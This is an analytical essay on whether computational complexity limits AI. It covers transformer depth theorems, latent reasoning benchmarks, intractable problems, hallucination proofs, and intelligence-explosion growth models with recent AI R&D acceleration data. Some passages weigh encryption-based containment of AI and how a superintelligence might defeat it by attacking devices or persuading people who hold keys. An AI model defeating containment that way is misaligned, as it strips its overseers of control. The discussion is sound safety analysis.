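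Voting works only if each call handles a small step. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves with a 1% error rate per move, two calls would almost never agree on a correct sequence, and by Meyerson and colleagues' formula the cost would be about 23,000 times higher. Voting also relies on different calls making different mistakes. If the most likely answer to a step is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared mistakes by discarding responses that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from calls in which the reasoning had gone wrong. One difficult step still took 18 rounds of voting.

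The run made no errors, so it is a counterexample to Sikka and Sikka's broader claim about agents, because the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks. But people had supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and the software stored the position between calls. Many real tasks have no known division into small steps that each have a clear right answer, and finding such a division may be the hardest part.

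### What recent models can do in their heads

The single-pass theorems apply most directly when a model has to answer at once. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested this case in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025). He gave models fairly easy competition problems, allowed no reasoning tokens, and estimated how long a human contestant would need for a problem that the model solves half the time. This time was about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact number.

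A second set of measurements concerns function composition. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent reasoning on natural facts* (2026), Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, without writing anything in between. GPT-4 answered about 10% of these two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, answered 60%. On three-step questions, they scored about 4% and 34%. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions.

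The theorem by Peng and colleagues about composing two functions applies to a single layer, but these models have many. Nothing in the theory prevented GPT-4 from answering two-step questions, and later models were much better at them. GPT-4's failures were probably due to what it had learned, not to a limit of the architecture. The same may be true of newer models' failures on four-step questions, since four lookups in a row are few compared with the number of layers in a large model.

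Greenblatt's scores for Gemini 3 Pro include a boost from meaningless filler text. When the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, the model's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. This is compatible with the theory, because filler tokens let a network do more computation in parallel without adding depth. It also complicates He and colleagues' experiments, which replaced the chain with filler. The replacement removes the chain's information, but filler can itself help some models, so the remaining accuracy may be higher than a model could achieve from the question alone.

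### Rising capability at nearly constant depth

More capable models don't seem to be much deeper than less capable ones, which suggests that the number of layers is not the main limit on capability. Sheffield and colleagues find that the longest computation open models can do without writing a token closely tracks their number of layers, and that it has grown only slowly in recent years. Replying to concerns about Astra's architecture, OpenAI's chief scientist also said that the company's frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. OpenAI has not published the number of layers in these models, so outsiders can't check this.

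Capability has risen a great deal over the same period. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, gives that model 167. The scale has no natural zero, so the differences between these scores cannot be read as percentages.

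Doubling a network's depth could help much more on some problems than on others. If the trend Merrill and Sabharwal measured for shuffled cups holds, going from 60 layers to 120 would raise the longest list of shuffles a network can follow from about 57,000 to more than 300 million. For a problem without a merging shortcut, twice as many layers would allow only about twice as many dependent steps in a pass.

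The larger change since GPT-4 is that models now write long chains of thought before they answer. This gives them far more serial steps for a hard problem, although each pass is about as shallow as before. The rise in the index is therefore compatible with the theorems. It counts against the forecast that shallow passes would soon stop progress, but it doesn't show that serial depth is unimportant, because chains of thought also supply it. Training data, model size and the use of tools changed as well, and the index can't separate their effects.

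Mathematics is a harder test than most benchmarks, since a proof can depend on many correct steps in a row and nobody can have memorised the solution to an open problem. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called the results extraordinarily impressive. One is the first construction of a non-sofic group, which settles what he understands to be one of the most important open problems in group theory. Another is a proof that, when every connection in a network is given one of k colours, the network size at which a single-coloured triangle becomes unavoidable grows faster than exponentially in k. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

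These results are hard to reconcile with a general inability to reason beyond a few dozen moves, which some readers had inferred from the puzzle experiments. They are seriously incomplete as evidence about complexity limits, however, because an announcement lists the problems a model solved but not the ones it tried and failed to solve. Without the failures, nobody can tell how success depends on the length or depth of the argument. Solving ten particular problems also does not show how a model would do in the worst case, which is what most of the theorems concern.

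Gowers also argues that models are not yet better than people at every part of mathematics, because their speed would then have already produced many more results. He notes that they solved nearly all of their most famous problems by finding a counterexample, as with the Jacobian conjecture and the unit distance conjecture, though they can also prove difficult statements. He has no firm explanation for this pattern, and he wrote in August 2026 that he fully expected the models' abilities to keep changing rapidly.

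## Do intractable problems cap what any intelligence can do?

Engineers can get around many of a transformer's limits by letting it write more tokens, run code or use a different architecture. None of these would help with a problem that takes too long to solve on every possible machine. If enough important tasks are like this, they could limit even a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person.

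### The argument from hardness

Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or calculate its limits, because the word has no technical definition. Hardness does have one, and if P and NP differ, even the cleverest solver has no efficient method for an NP-hard problem. Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, thinks that warnings about superintelligence usually assume it has godlike powers of computation before asking whether it could seize the power grid. In his view, hard problems would limit such a system just as they limit people. He also suggests that engineers use hard problems to contain AI, as cryptographers use them to protect messages, though he doesn't claim to know how to turn this into a general method for AI safety.

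Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argues that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who can make progress on them need never fear a lack of work. He expects machines to take over more and more tasks but to remain unable to do plenty of others.

Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes Myhrvold and fills in the steps that arguments of this kind leave unstated:

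1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Nobody can solve problems in these classes beyond small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five premises hold, AI systems will have little effect on the world, even taken together. Gwern considers every premise questionable or false. (The last two concern consequences and matter most for an AI that improves AI. Adams does not commit himself to them.)

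Myhrvold's examples weaken his argument. He names chess and Go as the most impressive successes of AI, but deciding who wins at Go when the board can be any size is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP. Programs still beat the best human players. He also gives no reason to think people can do the mathematics that is too hard for computers.

Gwern quotes Aaronson's view that if P ≠ NP, this would plausibly limit people as well as machines. Aaronson adds that to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb that work better than the ones people got from evolution, not a fast method for every NP problem.

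### A shortest tour of 85,900 cities

Researchers have solved a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities, finding a tour and proving that no shorter one exists. The standard exact method takes about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities, so it would have needed roughly 10^25,868 steps. The "cities" came from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories, and a program called Concorde solved it in 2005 and 2006, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. Cook, Espinoza and colleagues (2008) put the computation at more than 136 years of processor time.

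Concorde first solves an easier problem rather than comparing tours one by one. A solution to this problem may use fractions of a road or several separate loops, as long as the roads at each city add up to two. Every real tour meets this condition, so the easier problem's minimum can't be longer than the shortest tour.

Suppose two valleys have three villages each. Villages in the same valley are 1 km apart, and those in different valleys are 10 km apart. The easier problem's best solution is a separate loop in each valley, for a total of 6 km. That isn't a tour, so the program adds the rule that at least two roads must connect the valleys, which every tour obeys. The minimum rises to 24 km. A tour of that length exists, so it must be the shortest. For larger lists the program adds a great many such rules, and it splits the problem into cases when it can't find any more that help. In the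 worst case this could still take exponential time.

The same technique can show how good an approximate answer is. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists 1,904,711 places around the world. The university reports that in December 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of them that was at most 0.076% longer than the shortest possible one. By 2007 this limit was down to 0.0474%, according to Gwern, which is less than 5 km on a journey of 10,000 km.

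Closing the last of the gap between the best known tour and the lower bound can be very hard, and the number of cities is a poor predictor of how hard. The University of Waterloo's *FNC19402* lists a problem with only 19,402 points as open, although the best known tour is just 12 units longer than the lower bound of 59,275. Cook, in *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem*, disputes the popular belief that realistic examples are impossible to solve exactly. The asymptotic result does not rule out exact answers at many practical sizes.

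### Other ways around the worst case

Some methods are slow only on rare inputs. Quicksort, a popular way to sort a list, can need about 500 billion comparisons for a million items, but for items in random order it needs about 25 million on average. Gwern notes that an attacker can slow down a server by sending it lists in a bad order. Without such an attacker, programmers can usually ignore the worst case.

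Real problems often have structure that a program can exploit. In satisfiability, the task is to set each variable in a formula to true or false so that the formula is true. Engineers translate planning problems into this form. Gwern cites a 2012 paper in which a program solved a satellite planning problem with 19.89 million variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. The number of possible settings has about six million digits, but the program never had to undo a choice.

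Approximation helps with some problems much more than others. Suppose every condition in a satisfiability problem involves three different true-or-false variables and fails for one of their eight possible settings. Setting the variables at random meets 87.5% of the conditions on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee any higher share, even when some setting meets all the conditions. This is again a worst-case result, so programs may still do better on typical problems.

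Engineers can also change the task. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, so its designers put barcodes on the floor. Gwern's list includes randomised and quantum algorithms, but no known algorithm of either kind solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

Predicting protein structure combines several of these ways around intractability. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. In simplified models that place the chain on a grid, finding the fold with the lowest energy is NP-hard. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments determine them. DeepMind later released predictions for about 200 million proteins.

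The hardness result still holds after AlphaFold 2, which learned from known structures and from related sequences in other species. It isn't designed to find the lowest-energy fold of every possible chain. Proteins in living things are also special cases. A cell can't use a protein that takes exponential time to fold, so evolution favours sequences that fold quickly and reliably.

### How much further a better solver can get

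The third premise, that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems, is true of some methods. Suppose a person does one step per second, a computer does a billion, and a future machine does a million times as many as the computer. The table gives the largest n that each can handle in a day.

| Steps needed | Person | Computer | Future machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 16 | 46 | 66 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 119 | 336 | 481 |
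| n³ | 44 | About 44,000 | About 4.4 million |

If a method takes 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size n, a machine a million times faster raises the largest n it can handle in the same time by only about 20. A better method can help much more. With a method that takes 1.1ⁿ steps, the original machine can solve larger problems than the faster machine using 2ⁿ steps, even though both methods take exponential time.

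Travelling salesman records rose mainly because methods improved. The largest solved problem had 49 cities in 1954 and 85,900 in 2006, according to the University of Waterloo. With the n²2ⁿ method alone, a computer a billion times faster would have raised a 49-city record to only 77. The premise therefore underestimates what an agent good at finding methods could do. NP-hardness restricts which methods can be found, but it doesn't settle how many useful inputs a new method might handle.

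### Limits that remain

Around 2016, a complexity theorist who writes as lazygraduatestudent replied to Gwern in an online discussion, accepting that constant factors and average cases weaken complexity barriers but arguing that many natural problems are hard both in theory and in practice. The theorist's examples were scheduling an airline's flights, finding proofs, finding bugs in code, and protein folding. Protein folding now looks like a poor example, at least for predicting structures, which shows how difficult it is to tell in advance which hard problems will become solvable in practice.

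lazygraduatestudent also claimed that computers' answers to such problems would stay extremely far from optimal, even if they were better than people's. That doesn't follow from hardness. Nobody has proved which tour of the 1.9 million places is the shortest, but the best known tour is within a twentieth of a percent of it.

Cryptography offers the clearest limit. AES, a standard encryption method, has at least 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but decades of failed attempts to find one are good evidence that there isn't. Even a proof that P differs from NP wouldn't rule one out, because codes must be hard to break with typical keys, not only in the worst case. RSA is less secure in the long run, since a large enough quantum computer could break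 it. *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI systems or people can do. This is too strong, and the piece itself includes a comment by its author that even a superintelligence probably couldn't break some codes.

lazygraduatestudent imagines two simple devices, joined by a wire, that can only edit text and encrypt it. A superintelligence could read the messages only by breaking the code or getting access to a device. Gwern answers that attackers go after the devices. Leaked documents show that the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, tapped cables and exploited software bugs, and an AI might send a drone to listen to someone's keyboard. The theorist replied that an AI that needs physical access isn't omnipotent, and that people would know what they had to guard.

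Both points apply to the barriers that Adams suggests. Encryption can stop an AI from reading a file, and a digital signature can stop it from forging a command, but neither can stop it from persuading someone who holds the key. To do useful work with encrypted data, an AI will also normally need it decrypted. The barriers therefore depend on people and devices, and complexity theory offers no guarantees about either.

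**Quantum systems** are often too large to simulate exactly. An ordinary computer generally has to store 2ⁿ numbers to describe n two-state particles. Fifty particles take about 10¹⁵ numbers, and 300 take about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Gwern points out that a quantum computer with a few hundred such particles might do the simulation directly. He calls this an example of constant factors, but the advantage would come from the number of steps growing more slowly as the system gets larger, since each step on a quantum computer takes far more resources. Some problems would probably remain hard even for a quantum computer, such as finding the lowest-energy state of an arbitrary quantum system.

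**Chaotic systems** are hard to predict because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An initial error of one part in a thousand then grows a thousandfold in about 20 days and ruins the forecast. Making the measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only another 20 days. A faster computer wouldn't be enough, because the forecast is limited by the precision of the data. Gwern responds that an AI could try to control what it can't predict, an idea he traces to a lecture on weather by John von Neumann. This may work for a machine or a building, but nobody can yet control the weather on a large scale. lazygraduatestudent suspects that the world's reaction to a political move may also be impossible to predict accurately.

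Perfect play is out of reach in large games. In 2007, researchers worked out perfect play for checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰. One theorist doubts that even a quantum computer the size of the galaxy could always tell who should win from a random Go position. No theorem rules out a computer that could, because the hardness results for Go concern boards of unlimited size. A shortcut for the ordinary 19 × 19 board could exist, though nobody has any idea what it would be.

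### How much room is there above people?

These limits apply to people too, so how much of an advantage an AI could have depends on how far human performance is from the limit. Human chess players are far from it. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. By the standard rating formula, Komodo would score about 94% against him. Research that Gwern cites found that Go professionals lose about 1.2 percentage points of their chance of winning with every move. The programs that beat them don't play perfectly either.

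A game's difficulty can even increase a better player's advantage. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. Chess and Go are so hard that the best human players fall far short of perfect play, which leaves room for a program to beat them.

Other tasks may have little room for improvement. If a delivery company's routes are already within 2% of the shortest, no intelligence can shorten them by more than 2%. A superintelligence might also do no better than human forecasters at predicting the weather on a particular day next year. Complexity theory doesn't show how many important tasks resemble Go and how many resemble these two.

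lazygraduatestudent agrees with Gwern that a superintelligence would dominate people even on hard problems without being omnipotent. Their remaining disagreement concerns whether it would be anything more than a very fast human. The theorist argues that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any procedure, and so could in principle follow an AI's reasoning, perhaps a million times more slowly. At that rate, one day of the AI's work would take a person about 2,700 years. Gwern replies that people also have limited memory, and that a notepad can't replace another hundred billion neurons. A person who mechanically carried out a program's steps would not necessarily understand its strategy either.

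### Is hallucination inevitable?

Computability theory studies which problems a machine can solve given unlimited time. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use it to argue that language models will always make things up. They treat a model as a program with one output for each input, and the truth as a function that gives the correct output. By their definition, a model hallucinates if it gets at least one input wrong at every stage of its training.

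The proof starts by numbering the models at all stages of training, along with all possible inputs. It then defines f to differ from model 1's output on input 1, from model 2's output on input 2, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. If f instead differs from the outputs of all the first k models on each input k, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The f in this proof is computable, though some accounts attribute the result to functions that no computer can compute. The proof rules out a single model that can learn every computable function. (Banerjee and co-workers made a related argument in 2024 from the halting problem, which no program can solve in general.) Xu and colleagues construct f to contradict the models, so the proof doesn't show that a model must be wrong about the capital of France. They accept that the theorem doesn't apply to models that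 get additional information from databases or tools.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply that a model can be wrong on infinitely many prompts and still rarely give a wrong answer. For example, if prompt number k comes up with probability 1/2^k, a model that is right on the first 20 prompts and wrong on all the others would make an error only about once in a million queries.

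Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of error as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises every answer it has seen and returns a blank for anything else. They acknowledge that this could take an impossible amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm. Their theorem doesn't show that either can be fixed in practice, and it assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training data.

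### Can anyone model a complex system well enough?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) challenge that assumption in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because human intelligence comes from the human body in its natural and social surroundings, a complex system that mathematics can describe only in part. In their view, faster computers wouldn't help, because a computer can only run a model that someone has obtained.

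Their formal argument concerns **ergodic** processes, in which one individual's average over a long time equals the average over all possible histories. Their counterexample, from Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth over many players grows by 5% per round, but a typical player loses about 5% per round, because one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9. The average over players is therefore a poor predictor of any one player's outcome.

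Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings aren't ergodic, so the cases a model handles after training will differ from its training data, and good results in training don't guarantee good performance later. They don't think this problem is solved by the ability of a large enough network to approximate any continuous function, because training might not find the right weights and there might be no stable function to find. They also reject the proposal that a computer could simulate a brain's physics, because nobody could measure the state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles.

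These answers are reasonable, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove impossibility. People also learn from a limited past and then act in a changing world, and Landgrebe and Smith say the brain can respond well to new situations without preparation. As materialists, they accept that a physical system does this. To rule out an artificial system that does the same, they would have to show that its designers need an adequate model of the brain, but Go programs beat people without any model of how a player's brain works.

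Landgrebe and Smith also examine the evidence from benchmarks. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They concede that flawed tests don't support their claim of impossibility, and that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to avoid such flaws. They still predict that better tests will show models failing on material absent from their training data, and they cite the puzzle experiments by Shojaee and colleagues as early evidence.

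Gowers describes AI systems solving open mathematical problems, which is hard to reconcile with this prediction. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike conversations and most jobs. To test their claim on such tasks, they and their critics would first have to agree on what performance counts as general intelligence.

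## Would complexity slow an AI that improves AI?

AI systems now help with AI research, so each generation could in principle build a better successor in less time than its own development took. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam considers a sudden explosion of this kind almost certainly impossible.

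His main reason is computational complexity. Nobody can model a molecule exactly if it has more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods take about N² steps for a system of size N. If designing a mind were similar, a mind of intelligence N would take N² units of work to design.

### Naam's arithmetic

Suppose building an AI of intelligence n takes n² units of work, and a team of researchers with a combined intelligence of 1 can do 4 units in the time available. The team can then build an AI of intelligence 2. That AI works twice as fast as the team, so it does 8 units in the same time and can build a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.83.

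In the original version of his post, which Gwern quotes, Naam gave a much lower figure. He wrote that the successor would be only 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. Twice the work yields √2 times the intelligence, or 1.41, and dividing this by the AI's own intelligence of 2 gives 0.71. The division is a mistake, because the 1.41 is already a comparison with the AI that the team built. (Gwern points out that the AI could always match itself by making a copy.)

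In the corrected figures in Naam's current text, the successor is about 40% more intelligent than the first AI, the next one is 19% more intelligent than the successor, and the gains keep shrinking. In the example, the levels are 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and they never pass 4, which is double the first AI's level. Naam concludes that there is no takeoff.

Even this ceiling would be four times the intelligence of the whole team that built the first AI. Gwern objects that neither Good nor Vernor Vinge, the writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, required intelligence to grow forever. An explosion that stopped well above the human level could still change the world.

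### What happens if the work accumulates

The ceiling depends on the assumption that each generation has the same amount of time and must do all the work of building its successor from scratch. An AI of intelligence 4 does 16 units of work in that time, which is exactly the amount needed to build a mind of intelligence 4, so it can only rebuild itself.

Researchers usually build on earlier work. Companies do train new models from scratch, but they keep the methods they have discovered. The calculation below, which is neither Naam's nor Gwern's, keeps Naam's rule about the effort required but lets each generation build on previous ones.

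Let I be intelligence, measured by how fast a mind does AI research, and let the total work needed to reach level I be I^p. Naam's example has p = 2. Since work proceeds at rate I,

d(I^p)/dt = I

The left side equals pI^(p−1) × dI/dt, so

dI/dt = I^(2−p) / p

One unit of time is how long a mind at level 1 would need to repeat all the work that led to it. Starting from level 1, the solution is e^t for p = 1, and for any other p it is

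I = (1 + (p − 1)t/p)^(1/(p−1))

| p | Naam's version, starting over each time | Work accumulates | Level after 10 units of time, if work accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No ceiling: 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and so on | 1/(1 − t)² | Infinite after 1 unit |
| 1 | No ceiling: doubles every generation | e^t | About 22,000 |
| 1.5 | Ceiling of 8 | (1 + t/3)² | 19 |
| 2 | Ceiling of 4 | 1 + t/2 | 6 |
| 3 | Ceiling of 2.8 | √(1 + 2t/3) | 2.8, and still rising |

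Intelligence becomes infinite in finite time if p is below 1 and grows exponentially if p equals 1. If p is above 1, growth is polynomial, so it keeps slowing in percentage terms but never reaches a ceiling. With p = 2, for example, each further level takes two units of time. Even if the work required rose exponentially with intelligence, intelligence would keep growing without a ceiling, though only about as fast as the logarithm of time. Naam is therefore right that work that grows as N² prevents a runaway on fixed hardware, but his ceiling comes from assuming that every generation starts again.

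The value in the top row is infinite partly because the equation lets each small improvement speed up research at once, but a real improvement may have to wait for a training run that takes months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this delay the generation time and argues that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the delay rapidly approaches zero. With a fixed delay, p = 0.5 produces the sequence 2, 8, 128, which grows very fast but stays finite.

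For p above 1, intelligence can still grow exponentially if computing power does. If the available compute grows at an exponential rate g and the work speeds up in proportion, intelligence eventually grows at rate g/(p − 1). That rate equals g if p = 2 and half of g if p = 3. In Naam's version with p = 2, doubling the compute of every generation doubles the ceiling. Gwern makes the general point without the equation, saying that Naam assumes fixed resources and that the same diminishing returns could be described as each doubling of intelligence needing more compute than the last.

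Runaway growth could return if smarter systems also earned or built more hardware. If compute grew in proportion to I^a, the equation would produce runaway growth for any a greater than p − 1. For p = 2, compute would have to grow faster than intelligence.

### Complexity theory does not supply the exponent

The argument depends on p, and Naam gets its value by analogy with chemistry, where N is the size of a physical system. In his argument, N is the intelligence of the finished product, and no theorem connects the two. Complexity classes also apply only to well-defined problems, and "design a better AI" has no agreed input or way to measure the input's length. Hardness results in chemistry, such as those for protein folding, are also worst-case results.

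A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, treats the design of new machines as a question for complexity theory. Its author, who has studied complexity theory, finds it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in computer chess. In the post's model, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after time T it reaches about T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The author accepts that nobody knows whether machine design behaves this way, and puts the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion. This seems a fair response to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but it doesn't settle the size of the exponent.

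When p is near 1, small differences in it matter a great deal. After half a unit of time, the level is 1.8 with p = 0.9 and 1.6 with p = 1.1, so early data could hardly distinguish the two cases. After nine units, the level is infinite with p = 0.9 and about 395 with p = 1.1.

### Small advantages, compounding and copies

Gwern argues that AI could have large consequences even if p is well above 1 and each generation is only slightly better than the last. The consequences would be small only if slightly better problem-solving brought only slightly larger rewards and those rewards made little difference in the long run. Gwern disputes both assumptions.

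He argues that a small advantage often wins outright. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of waste from its routes may gain a good deal when profit margins are only a few per cent. He also notes that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as a cat's. He thinks additional neurons brought diminishing returns, yet humans came to control the planet. How much a small advantage is worth is an empirical question, and the answer differs between fields. In weather forecasting, for example, a slightly better forecast does not drive every other forecaster out of business.

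Advantages can also build up over many attempts. If the chess program Komodo won 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen, in line with their ratings, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Advantages also compound when a result is the product of several abilities. A researcher who is 10% better at each of five such abilities produces 61% more. Whether real projects have this structure, and whether rivals can copy or cancel the advantage before it builds up, are empirical questions.

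Gwern lastly points out that software can be copied. Producing a world-champion Go player takes millions of children and at least 15 years of training, but a company can copy a Go program to another computer. Millions of human-level systems could therefore transform society without solving any problem that people can't. In the growth equation, extra copies speed up the work as extra compute does, and leave p unchanged.

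Nobody doubts that programs can be copied. It is much less clear how much research a thousand copies would do, because some experiments must finish before others can start, and all of them need hardware. Naam has argued in a later post that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

### How strong is the feedback now?

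Economists usually study this question through returns to research. *The AI explosion might never happen* describes a parameter r, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. On fixed hardware, software progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the growth equation, r equals 1/p.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate the ways past AI progress affects further progress. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Past progress can make further improvements easier or harder to find. It also makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems can find improvements faster.

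Each link's strength is its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the rate of new improvements by 0.5%. The loop through capability then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding the direct effect of past progress gives the total. With human labour and compute held fixed, progress accelerates by itself only if the total exceeds 1. For the growth equation, the total is 2 − p, which exceeds 1 exactly when p is below 1.

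Older industries fall well short of self-accelerating progress. Naam cites Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, then used those to design the next generation. Yet the doubling time for chips stayed roughly constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors required ever more research effort. Intel is an imperfect guide to AI, however, because faster chips helped its engineers but couldn't take over most of their work.

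Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with Epoch's index. They calculate that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration in AI progress to sustain itself. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents launched. They stress that both the model and the data are very uncertain, and they see signs that the gain per point has been rising.

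Naam estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) that the feedback loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues from the same month imply only about 1.7 times. A gap this large shows how little anyone knows about the strength of the feedback.

Naam also looks at how AI systems perform inside the companies that build them. OpenAI reported that its models, working without human help, completed 86% of internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that their success rate is 80% on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. On programming tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the same rate on three-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that benchmarks exaggerate how much research AI can do alone.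 Anthropic's data also suggest this, since its models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

Newer evidence shows that AI can speed up research considerably without working alone. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

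METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this figure is very uncertain. If it is right, AI added about 70% to the earlier rate of progress.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and at 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

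The new figure warrants caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. According to Infobae, METR also acknowledges that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real progress, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

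The report's most striking figure, and its least reliable, comes from informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how its questions were framed.

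A doubling in the rate of progress does not necessarily mean that the acceleration can sustain itself. The threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model applies when compute is fixed, but Anthropic's compute was still growing. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, mentions sceptics who attribute Anthropic's gains to spending on compute, which is growing even faster. In a separate analysis that Noahpinion summarises, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. The growth equation would produce this pattern with p above 1 and rapidly growing compute.

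METR's result weakens one of Naam's arguments from September, that there was no sign yet of an acceleration. METR also found no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, though it isn't confident about this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow the same pattern as mathematics, where models improved very quickly once they could work very persistently on many fairly accessible problems.

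These estimates all measure returns to research effort, and none is based on a complexity class. A proof that P differs from NP would not change the 9%, the 15% or the 1.9.

### Do forecasters use complexity bounds?

The methods behind the best-known forecasts do not require a complexity bound. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to past scores, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity as it approaches a finite date. It compares how well each curve predicts scores left out of the fit. Three of the four measures it examined show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

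The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, extends the trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete and adds estimates of how much AI speeds up research. The Forecasting Research Institute collects probabilities from experts and experienced forecasters. Some respondents may consider computational hardness, but they don't have to derive their forecasts from a theorem.

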